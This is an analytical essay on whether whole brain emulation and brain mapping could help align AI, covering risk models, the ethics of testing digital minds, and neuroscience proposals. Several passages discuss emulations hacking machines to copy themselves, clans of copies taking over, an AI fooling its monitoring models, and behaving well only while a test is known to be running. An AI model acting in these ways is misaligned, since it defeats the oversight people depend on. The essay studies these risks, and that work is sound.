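The change might be sudden rather than slow. The 2008 roadmap warned that a late breakthrough in modelling neurons could bring human emulation suddenly, and owners could start copying emulations at once. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom also saw a drawback in a slow change, because it makes a world with several competing powers more likely, which he thought would be bad overall.

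Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that the risk probably depends on the order in which the technologies arrive. They thought it generally safer for emulation to come sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. If a working emulation existed in 2026, all the world's AI chips together could run about 2,000 copies. If emulation arrived after computing had become 1,000 times cheaper, the same spending would buy enough to run two million.

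This is a good argument about emulation considered alone, but it leaves out how hurrying might affect other AI. Some of the advantage is also already gone, because hardware gets cheaper every year that researchers spend collecting biological data.

Eckersley and Sandberg also thought it might be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understood them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. Many people's scans would presumably be in storage by the time the models worked, so the first emulations would be a varied group instead of copies of one volunteer. They called this prediction weaker and more dependent on the scenario. Scanning early also looks impractical. The first human connectome would cost around $100 billion, so nobody will be storing thousands of scans, and a team that scanned people before it had a working model might label the wrong molecules.

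Eckersley and Sandberg's other main concern was computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if people can enforce property rights over computing, but is more likely to destabilise relations between countries if computing is easy to steal. For example, a criminal or a hostile state could run stolen copies of a weapons expert, or an emulation could break into other machines to run more copies of itself. Eckersley and Sandberg thought publishing the methods and software would make emulation safer if computers were secure, but might make it more dangerous if computers were insecure. They tentatively favoured open research.

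The first emulations would be awkward to steal. Copying 3.5 petabytes over a 100-gigabit-per-second link takes more than three days, and the thief would then need about 20,000 chips to run the copy. Denser hardware would weaken this protection. But the risk of someone kidnapping and enslaving a digital copy of a person would give governments a reason to police large data centres, and this policing would also make it harder for an unaligned AI to hide in one.

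### Altered copies and concentrated power

An emulation that kept its original's values on the first day might not keep them for long. At five times human speed, it would live through 50 years in a decade, and people's values can change a lot in 50 years. It could also edit itself. Eth argues that emulations would try to avoid edits that turned them into something they didn't want to be. But a careful emulation could still make mistakes. If each edit had a 1% chance of changing its values without anyone noticing, then after 100 edits the chance of at least one such change would be:

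1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Salamon, who is otherwise fairly positive about emulation, warned that edited brains "can become inhuman fast". Competition could encourage this. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarises a workshop at which Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder and AI safety funder, asked what would happen if an emulation could gain an advantage by giving up part of its humanity. Emulations that refused to do so would fall behind.

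This is a serious problem for plans to create an aligned superintelligence by gradually enhancing a good person. The 2026 essay points out that small biochemical changes already alter personality, and making someone far more intelligent would be a much larger change. Developers would probably find the result harder to interpret than a system they had designed. Everyone else would also have to stop improving ordinary AI in the meantime, even though improving it would be a much easier way to get a more capable system.

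Copying creates a different danger. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman argues that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. A copy of someone may not mind shutting down at the end of a task if many others carry on with the same goals. Such a group could cooperate far better than a company or an army of separate people. Salamon raised the possibility that a single clan of copies could take over economically or by hacking. At the 2019 workshop, Carboncopies founder Randal Koene asked what would happen if one bad person uploaded themselves first.

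A dictator who had not been uploaded could still copy one loyal official thousands of times and restore any copy from a saved file if its loyalty wavered. Digital people don't age, so such a government might last a very long time. 80,000 Hours counts permanent totalitarianism among the worst possible results of emulation. High costs would offer little protection at first, because only states and very large companies, which already have a lot of power, could afford to run emulations.

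The case for emulation also rests partly on the ability to save and restore a person. Salamon suggested testing the same person repeatedly from the same saved state, then giving the copies carefully designed roles, so that an organisation of emulations would be much more predictable than one of ordinary people. That predictability could be useful to a secret police force as well as to an alignment team.

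### Why Bostrom thought brain-inspired AI was the least safe

Eth compares three kinds of AI by how closely they resemble a human brain, and argues that two effects determine how safe each one is. The more a system resembles a brain, the messier it is, and the harder it is to align with the values its developers choose. But a system that resembles a brain very closely also inherits compassion and other human safeguards. Adding the two effects gives a J-shaped curve. Safety is moderate for machine-learned AI, lowest for brain-inspired AI, which is messy but lacks those safeguards, and highest for emulation.

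The curve illustrates an argument and is not based on data. Bostrom agreed about the low point. In The Conversation, he argued that brain-inspired AI is undesirable because its developers could succeed without fully understanding what they had built, much as a student can pass an exam by copying a classmate's answers. He preferred AI that programmers worked out mathematically from first principles, since that would force them to understand it.

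The leading AI systems of 2026, by contrast, are very large networks trained with a great deal of computing, and nobody designs the mechanisms that form inside them. This is much closer to using brute computing force in place of insight, another path that Bostrom disliked for the same reason. Machine-learned AI has therefore turned out messier than the comparison assumed, and the safety gap between it and brain-inspired AI is probably smaller than Bostrom and Eth thought. Brain-inspired AI could still be worse if it kept learning after its developers had finished testing it, or if it copied human drives such as ambition without the drives that restrain them.

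Eth favours speeding up emulation only if this doesn't make brain-inspired AI more likely to arrive first. He suggests developing nanoscale probes that could record activity inside living synapses. He thinks emulation almost certainly needs such probes, while brain-inspired AI may not. The probes would also speed up brain-inspired AI somewhat, but he expects it to arrive at about the same time as emulation, and machine-learned AI to arrive much earlier or much later. A few years' help could then easily change which of the two brain-based technologies came first, without changing whether brain-inspired AI arrived before machine-learned AI. Eth made this argument in 2017. Nobody has built the probes, and machine-learned AI is now so far ahead that they would probably not change which technology arrives first.

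### Two dangerous transitions

Bostrom's main argument against seeking emulation first is that humanity would have to survive two transitions, one to emulation and then another to stronger AI. The second would follow because machine-learned AI doesn't have to fit the brain's design, so it can eventually become more powerful than any emulation. If strong AI came first and was aligned, it could help manage emulation later, leaving only one big risk to survive.

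Emulations could make the second transition safer, and *Superintelligence 27* lists several of Bostrom's reasons. Stronger AI would be less of a shock in a world that already had many fast digital minds. AI should be easier to control when its controllers are nearly as clever as it is. The group that first developed emulation might also gain a large enough lead to build AI without rushing. Bostrom concluded that emulation probably reduces the risk from the first transition, but that the total risk from both transitions is unclear.

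A small model shows what the answer depends on. Let A be the chance that strong AI causes a catastrophe if it arrives without emulations. Let E be the chance that the transition to emulation causes one, and B the chance that strong AI causes one later, in a world with emulations. If emulation comes first, the total risk is:

1 − (1 − E)(1 − B)

Suppose that A is 30% and E is 5%. If emulations halve the later risk, so that B is 15%, the total is 1 − 0.95 × 0.85 = 19%, well below 30%. If they reduce it only to 27%, the total is 1 − 0.95 × 0.73 = 31%, and emulation has made things slightly worse. Emulation comes out ahead only if it reduces the later risk by more than:

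(1 − A) × E / (1 − E) = 0.7 × 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 3.7 percentage points

| AI risk without emulation (A) | Risk from emulation (E) | Later AI risk (B) | Total with emulation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 15% | 19% |
| 30% | 5% | 27% | 31% |
| 80% | 5% | 75% | 76% |
| 5% | 5% | 2% | 7% |

The required reduction is about one percentage point if A is 80%, but five points if A is 5%, so in the second case emulations would have to remove the later risk completely. This is why Bostrom thought people pessimistic about solving alignment have more reason to want emulation first. Eth makes a related argument that if a team of fast, copied experts couldn't build safe AI, biological people would be even less likely to. That may be true of the technical problem, but B also depends on whether the copies' owners give them time to solve it and whether rivals use their own emulations to build stronger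 AI sooner.

Trying to get emulation first may also produce something else. Suppose that an emulation programme succeeds with probability p, leads to brain-inspired AI first with probability q, and otherwise changes nothing. Give brain-inspired AI a 40% risk of catastrophe, and use the favourable 19% for emulation. With p at 20% and q at 10%, the overall risk is:

0.2 × 19% + 0.1 × 40% + 0.7 × 30% ≈ 29%

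That is slightly lower than the 30% risk without the programme. Swapping p and q gives 31%, so a programme can increase the risk even if emulation itself would reduce it.

As of December 2026, p is very small unless governments pause AI. If p is 1% and q is zero, the programme lowers the risk by about a tenth of a percentage point, and a q of just over 1% would cancel that. A long pause would make p larger. The second transition would then come when the pause ended, and emulations would help only if they made that transition safer.

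### Whether safety measures would wrong the emulation

These arguments all treat emulations as tools or threats, but an accurate emulation of a human brain might also be conscious, and then its interests would matter. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that the usual methods for making AI safe would seriously wrong such a being.

They imagine a future in which governments ban stronger AI after a series of disasters in the 2030s, and by 2080 a company has turned to emulation to get around the ban. It builds an emulation called Emma from the scans of thousands of volunteers, so her mind is incoherent at first, and engineers adjust it by trial and error for the equivalent of millions of years. Once she can think clearly, they stage fake escapes to see whether she will harm anyone. If she chooses badly, they erase her memory, change her brain and try again.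 They also use fear and stress to discourage unwanted thoughts. The company then sells copies of her, including special editions for armies and totalitarian regimes.

Several of the ten wrongs that Bradley and Saad identify come directly from standard safety measures:

| Safety measure | Possible wrong |
|---|---|
| Keeping the emulation in a sealed virtual environment | Confinement |
| Making it believe that a test is real | Deception |
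| Monitoring its thoughts | Surveillance |
| Changing its goals and beliefs | Brainwashing |
| Limiting its abilities | Stunting |
| Deleting copies that fail tests | Destruction |

The other wrongs are to create Emma for such a purpose, to make her suffer, to exploit her labour, and to give her no say in the rules that govern her. Bradley and Saad don't claim that a typical emulation would go through all of this. The story's scale is also far beyond present hardware. One stage involves about ten million years of experience in under two calendar years, whereas 2,000 emulations running at five times human speed would need 1,000 years to accumulate that much. An emulation could still be wronged in these ways over a much shorter time.

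The company might reply that Emma's life is good overall, or that it could give her enough pleasure to make up for the harm. Bradley and Saad answer that a gift to one person can't make up for wronging another, and that many of the copies that suffered would no longer exist. The company might also argue that a less ethical rival would otherwise get there first. Bradley and Saad reply that if every company reasoned this way, together they would create the race they feared.

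Consent is a more promising answer, especially for an emulation of one particular volunteer. Unlike Emma, the volunteer could agree in advance to confinement and testing, and a faithful copy might not need years of adjustment. But the copy might change its mind, and it isn't obvious that the original's promise binds it. Consent is also hard to reconcile with deceptive tests, because someone who knows exactly when a test will happen can behave well until it is over.

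Safety and ethical treatment therefore conflict. Much of the case for emulation relies on being able to test, reset and copy people, and Salamon accepted that moral objections might prevent this. An emulation with the same rights as a person would be harder to control, though no harder than the people governments and companies already trust with dangerous work. Mistreatment could also be dangerous, since a copy with ordinary human motives would have good reason to resist its captors.

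The earliest emulations might fare worst. In Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain*, Sandberg warned that emulations might have rights and yet live "existences not worth experiencing", or be unable to express what they want. He also asked when to switch such a being off, or whether to store it indefinitely. Bradley and Saad point out that if people saved backups instead of deleting failed copies, someone would have to make sure nobody ever deleted the backups.

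They conclude that developers should delay any AI that merits moral consideration until they have resolved these problems. If Eckersley and Sandberg are right, delaying emulation would have a drawback, because computers would be cheaper by then and owners could run many more copies as soon as the first emulation worked.

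## Using brain data to align AI without a full emulation

Brain data may help alignment researchers before anyone builds a full emulation. Most people grow up caring about at least some other people. If neuroscientists could find the brain circuits responsible, AI developers could try to give an AI similar motives. Researchers could also train AI on recordings of brain activity, or use the methods of neuroscience to study how AI models work internally.

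### Byrnes's theory of steering circuits

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has made the best-known case for mapping the brain to align AI. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), he argues that the cortex, thalamus, striatum and cerebellum run large learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem do other work, including producing the innate signals that steer learning. Byrnes roughly estimates that 96% of the brain learns from scratch, according to the roadmap *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024). He calls the rest the steering subsystem.

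On this theory, children acquire values such as honesty through years of learning what leads to the social experiences that innate circuits make rewarding or painful.

Byrnes wants researchers to understand the steering circuits long before they understand the cortex. If they understand the cortex first, developers could build powerful AI on its learning algorithm without knowing how to make that AI compassionate. He thinks neuroscience is going in the wrong order, because most researchers with a talent for algorithms study how a reward changes the brain, and few study how the brain determines what is rewarding.

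The steering circuits are also harder to study than the fairly uniform cortex, because they contain perhaps a few thousand distinct groups of neurons. Laboratories characterise about ten groups a year, so at that pace the work would take centuries. A connectome could show which groups are most promising to study, but it would not replace the experiments.

The map would cover the hypothalamus and brainstem, including their links to the dopamine neurons that carry reward signals. Byrnes would like it to show which neuropeptides each cell releases and detects. Ideally it would come from human tissue, because human social drives may differ even from those of chimpanzees. The human hypothalamus is about 4 cubic centimetres, which is only 0.3% of the brain but eight times the volume of a whole mouse brain. In 2023 Byrnes hoped for whole primate connectomes in the 2020s and human ones in the 2030s.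 Those dates look too early, since there was still no complete mouse connectome at the end of 2026.

Some evidence supports the theory. In 2025 Catherine Dulac's lab at Harvard described neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that are active while a mouse is isolated, and others that become active when it rejoins its companions. Stronger evidence would be cells that respond to another animal's distress and make helping rewarding, even in animals raised without any chance to learn this. The theory would be in doubt if animals still developed normal social behaviour after researchers silenced such circuits from birth, or if species with very different social lives had nearly identical steering circuits.

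Research on songbirds suggests that learning and steering are not fully separate. A young bird memorises its tutor's song, and when it practises, its dopamine neurons signal whether the song sounds better or worse than expected. Mineault and colleagues explain that this signal comes from cortical areas involved in learning the tutor's song, so part of the bird's reward is itself learned. If human morality works similarly, a map of the innate circuits might explain why people absorb values from those around them but not show what those values are.

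### A plan to compare five brains

A more concrete plan comes from Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. Andrew Payne leads E11 Bio, the organisation developing protein barcodes for neurons. They want the US Congress to spend $150 million over five years on connectomes of five small mammals with contrasting social instincts:

- a male and a female laboratory mouse
- a prairie vole, which forms monogamous pairs
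- a tree shrew, which is highly territorial and closer to primates
- a naked mole-rat, which lives in unusually cooperative colonies

The project would complete the male mouse by the end of year two and add the three other species in year four. Wiring patterns that all the animals share could be basic parts of mammalian motivation, while differences could help explain why voles bond and tree shrews fight.

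The schedule is very optimistic, since Schons expects the first mouse connectome alone to take about five years. Mapping only one vole or mole-rat also makes it hard to tell whether a difference is between species or only between individuals. A vole that does not form lasting pairs, such as the meadow vole, would give a clearer comparison with the prairie vole than a mole-rat would, because the two voles are alike in most other ways.

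### The 2024 roadmap

Mineault and colleagues review eight proposals and sort most of them by whether each would make AI more robust to unexpected inputs, specify its goals better, or help people check what it is doing.

| Proposal | Hoped-for benefit | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the robustness of sensory systems | AI that is harder to fool | Better than undefended networks, but not than the best defences |
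| Build digital twins of whole animals, with bodies | AI with the safe habits of a brain | Partial models only |
| Build biophysically detailed brain models | The same | No complete model of any animal |
| Scale up models of human reasoning | Reasoning that people can follow | Mostly small problems |
| Train AI on brain data | Concepts closer to human ones | Gains in vision and speech, none yet in moral judgement |
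| Train AI in stages that resemble evolution | Humanlike mistakes and balanced goals | Largely untested |
| Infer the brain's reward functions | Prosocial motives | Progress in songbirds and flies, little in humans |
| Use neuroscience methods on AI models | Finding and correcting bad behaviour | Already in use |

Some researchers prefer to identify and reproduce only particular good human properties, such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate, because people also wage war and favour their own group.

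Anthony Zador, who wrote the section on evolution, illustrates the benefit of training in stages with a search through 20 yes-or-no choices. Trying every combination takes about a million attempts. If the searcher can confirm success after every four choices, the search takes at most 80 attempts, 16 for each of five stages. However, the searcher has to know what success looks like at each stage, and biologists know only roughly which abilities evolution produced in which order.

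### Copying the robustness of vision

Image-recognition networks can make mistakes that no person would. Mineault and colleagues show a photograph of a chihuahua that a standard network labels a microwave after a change too small for people to notice. Attackers can search for such changes.

In one experiment, researchers recorded about 8,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice looking at 5,100 images and measured how similar the neurons' responses were for different pairs of images. They then trained a network to classify pictures while keeping its own internal similarities close to the mouse's. On pictures with random noise added, this network was 22.5 percentage points more accurate than the same network trained without mouse data. Another team used recordings from 188 neurons in a high-level visual area of macaques and improved accuracy against deliberate attacks by 10 to 21 points.

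Both experiments compared the new network with an undefended one. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack a network during training and teach it the correct answers. Mineault and colleagues therefore ran their own comparison, with a small robust network standing in for the brain. They trained other networks to recognise simplified digits, each a list of 40 numbers, and then attacked them. With the smallest training set, the results were:

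| Training method | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 45% |
| Also matching the robust network's internal activity | 62% |
| Adversarial training | 68% |

Combining the two methods improved on adversarial training alone by at most one point. In a similar test with small photographs, the benefit of matching shrank and eventually disappeared as the researchers added noise equal to 5% or 10% of the signal, and recordings from real neurons are also noisy.

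A digital twin could remove much of that noise. Mineault and colleagues extrapolate that modellers could predict 80% of the predictable variation in a neuron's response after about three hours of recording from a macaque's primary visual cortex, or 26 hours from the higher visual area V4.

Even complete success would solve only a narrow problem, because an AI can see the world as accurately as a person does and still pursue the wrong goal. Robustness could matter more in the models that developers use to monitor or score other AI systems, because an AI that can fool those models may learn to do so.

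### Training AI on human brain recordings

Recordings of human brain activity might contain information about meaning and values. In 2024 a team led by Omer Moussa further trained speech models from three families on brain scans of people listening to stories. The models became better at recognising speech and telling types of sentence apart, and relied less on low-level features of the sound.

Nobody has shown a similar benefit for moral judgement. Mineault and colleagues report that another group trained language models on brain scans of people making moral decisions and found no effect. The dataset may have been too small.

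Brain data should also be compared with speech, which carries about 39 bits of information per second. In one list of results, the best rate for decoding text from MRI scans is about 7 bits per second. At these rates, an hour of scanning yields around 25,000 bits, compared with 140,000 from an hour of talking, and scanner time costs far more. Brain recordings are worth the expense only if they reveal something that people can't or won't say.

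### Working out what the brain rewards

Researchers can also look for the brain's goals by training artificial networks on different tasks and checking which network's activity is most like the brain's. This has not worked well. Scores on a leading benchmark for visual models barely changed in the six years before the roadmap. In one study, a network trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English were equally good at predicting the brain activity of people listening to podcasts, even though the listeners spoke only English. A good match doesn't show that the brain and the network share a goal.

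Dopamine is more direct evidence, because many dopamine neurons signal δ, the prediction error in temporal-difference learning. Rearranging the formula for δ gives the reward:

r = δ − γV(s′) + V(s)

To find r, researchers also need to know V, the animal's expected reward, but they can't determine V from recordings of δ alone. Subtracting any function Φ(s) from V(s) and adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward leaves δ unchanged. But reward functions that differ only in this way favour the same behaviour, so an AI could use any of them. A bigger problem is that dopamine neurons carry several kinds of signal, which change with the animal's internal state.

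Some of that variability might be worth copying. Water stops being rewarding once a person has drunk enough. Mineault and colleagues suggest that an AI with similar drives would get less and less reward from making paper clips, so it probably wouldn't turn the whole world into them. But not every human drive works this way. Food never becomes completely unrewarding, and the desire for money may use the same pathways.

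### Studying AI models as neuroscientists study brains

AI researchers have so far had the most success borrowing neuroscience's methods. Neuroscientists show an animal many stimuli to learn what a neuron responds to, then stimulate or silence the neuron to learn what it does. AI researchers do the same with artificial networks, where they can read every connection and there is no noise.

Single artificial neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to split a model's activity into components that are easier to interpret, much as neuroscientists do with sparse coding. In 2024 Anthropic amplified one such component in its Claude model, and the model kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge in conversations.

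In 2025 the company traced some of the steps in a model's reasoning. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated a representation of Texas before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that representation with one of California, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar methods could help reveal whether a model is lying or merely mistaken.

None of this requires a brain scan. Mineault and colleagues accept that AI researchers may already have taken many of the useful ideas from neuroscience, and think neuroscientists could now learn more by borrowing from AI.

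### An emulation as a specimen of human values

An emulation could also help with alignment even if nobody ever ran it. A reader's comment on *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* suggests that an AI could study an emulation to infer human values. This would avoid the cost of running the emulation and many of the ethical problems of testing and confining a digital person.

The scan would still cost around $100 billion. The AI would already have to be trustworthy, because people would struggle to check its reading of 170 trillion synapses. It might also need to run at least part of the emulation to work out what the person would want in a new situation.

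A single brain would also contain only one person's values. The 2022 essay *Cause Area* proposes training many partial models, each predicting one person's moral judgements, and having an advanced AI consult them as a "moral parliament". Each model's errors would need to be much smaller than the differences between people, or the parliament would not represent specific people. These models would be simulations, and developers could start building them now from interviews.

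### Four objections

Language models already contain a detailed picture of human values. They can explain why a remark was cruel and predict how people will judge an unfamiliar case, so brain data may have little to add. Supporters of brain mapping reply that a system can understand kindness without being kind. Marblestone and Payne compare this to a sociopath who behaves cooperatively but doesn't care about anyone. Zador and colleagues note that language models can produce sympathetic words and then act in ways that don't match them. Supporters are right that knowing differs from caring, but this doesn't show that copying a brain circuit would produce caring more reliably than training on good behaviour does.

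**Researchers could also ask people what they value.** This is cheap and works for some kinds of alignment with human concepts. When researchers trained vision models on people's judgements of which images were most alike, the models learned new categories from fewer examples and performed better on unfamiliar images. *Cause Area* responds that people remember and predict their own wellbeing poorly, and that brain imaging might separate a moral intuition from the excuses that follow it. But the intuition isn't always the better guide. Someone may feel disgust at a stranger and, on reflection, reject that feeling, and a brain scan can't show which of the two is the person's real value. However, interviews can't show how a brain comes to care about anything, which is what Byrnes most wants to know.

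Knowing how values arise in people doesn't tell developers how to install them in a machine. Steven Byrnes suggests that since developers choose an AI's reward function anyway, they could copy the relevant human drives, leave out the bad ones, and let the AI learn from there. The Future of Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* calls the result "social-instinct AGI", as opposed to "controlled AGI".

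This answer suits an AI that learns from rewards throughout its life, as a brain does. It suits a language model less well, because the model learns most of what it knows from text before it receives any reward. Human drives also depend on touch, faces and a long childhood, which an AI might not have. Those drives might not produce kindness toward much weaker beings either, since people aren't kind to microbes. Dogs can be friendly to both people and goats, so kindness doesn't seem to depend simply on similarity.

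Developers could test the idea on a small scale before anyone maps a human hypothalamus. They could give one group of artificial agents a candidate social drive from mouse research, and another group an ordinary reward for cooperating. They would then put both groups in new situations where agents can gain by harming others. If the first group behaved no better, the drive would probably be missing something important.

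**The same findings could make AI more capable.** Byrnes replies that developers don't need human social drives to build powerful AI, so research on those drives does little to help them. Even *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* concedes that connectomics might do more good than harm if it avoids the brain's learning algorithm.

This reply covers only some of the circuits. A curiosity drive would help an AI explore, and Zador and colleagues are interested in emotions partly because they provide feedback that drives learning. The reply also doesn't cover much of the 2024 roadmap. Mineault and colleagues want to favour safety over capabilities, but one project they recommend is simulating the whole mouse cortex, the part of the brain Byrnes would leave until last.

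### Favouring some neurotechnologies over others

These differences are a reason to fund neurotechnologies according to their expected effect on risk. *Cause Area* calls this differential neurotechnology development, which means building the most beneficial or risk-reducing tools before the others. It estimates that the world spends about $4 billion a year on tools for the brain and spinal cord, excluding drugs, and identifies only one effort with this stated goal, Elon Musk's company Neuralink.

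Devices that only read brain activity look safer than devices that also change it. An AI that hacked an implant that stimulates the brain could make an official more reckless or vengeful. A read-only device avoids most of that danger, though it could still show a manipulative AI whether its persuasion was working. Byrnes's argument also implies that funders should prioritize mapping the hypothalamus and brainstem over research on how the cortex learns.

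To make such choices workable, funders would need better forecasts and some control over how people use the results. *Cause Area* suggests several fairly cheap steps:

- Commission forecasts of specific events, such as when a brain scanner will predict a person's yes-or-no moral judgements with over 90% accuracy.
- Hold a workshop to design experiments that test Byrnes's hypotheses, for tens of thousands of dollars.
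- Set up a patent pool for less than $100,000, before any one company dominates the market.
- Pay for open-source software and help recruit volunteers for the most useful trials.
- Fund dedicated organisations to build the chosen tools, at tens of millions of dollars each over about five years.

The forecast about moral judgements needs a baseline. If most people agree about a case, a scanner could reach 90% accuracy without detecting anything specific to the individual. The scanner should have to beat a language model given the case and the person's earlier answers.

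Patents give funders more influence over devices than over AI algorithms, because a patent holder can refuse to license a device for harmful uses. Patents offer much less control over scientific knowledge. Once someone publishes a learning rule, any AI company can try a variation of it, so funders have to consider that risk before the research starts.

Labeling a project as safety research doesn't give funders enough information to decide whether to support it. Foresight Institute describes a project to measure how every neuron in *C. elegans* responds to its inputs, with the aim of making AI more predictable and controllable. The data would help people model worms, but much more work would be needed to make AI safer with it. Funders could ask each applicant which alignment experiment the data would make possible, and what an AI company could do with the same data.

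Timing may matter more than any of this. *Cause Area* estimated in 2022 that, with a concerted effort, neurotechnologies then in development could help with AI safety between 2032 and 2042. Summarizing their roadmap, *NeuroAI for AI safety*, Mineault and colleagues call it a "justified criticism" that neuroscience has moved too slowly to affect AI. The number of neurons that researchers can record at once doubles every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging, while the computing power used for AI doubles every 6 to 10 months. Unless AI development slows, large mapping projects will probably finish too late, but small experiments with artificial social drives could produce results much sooner.
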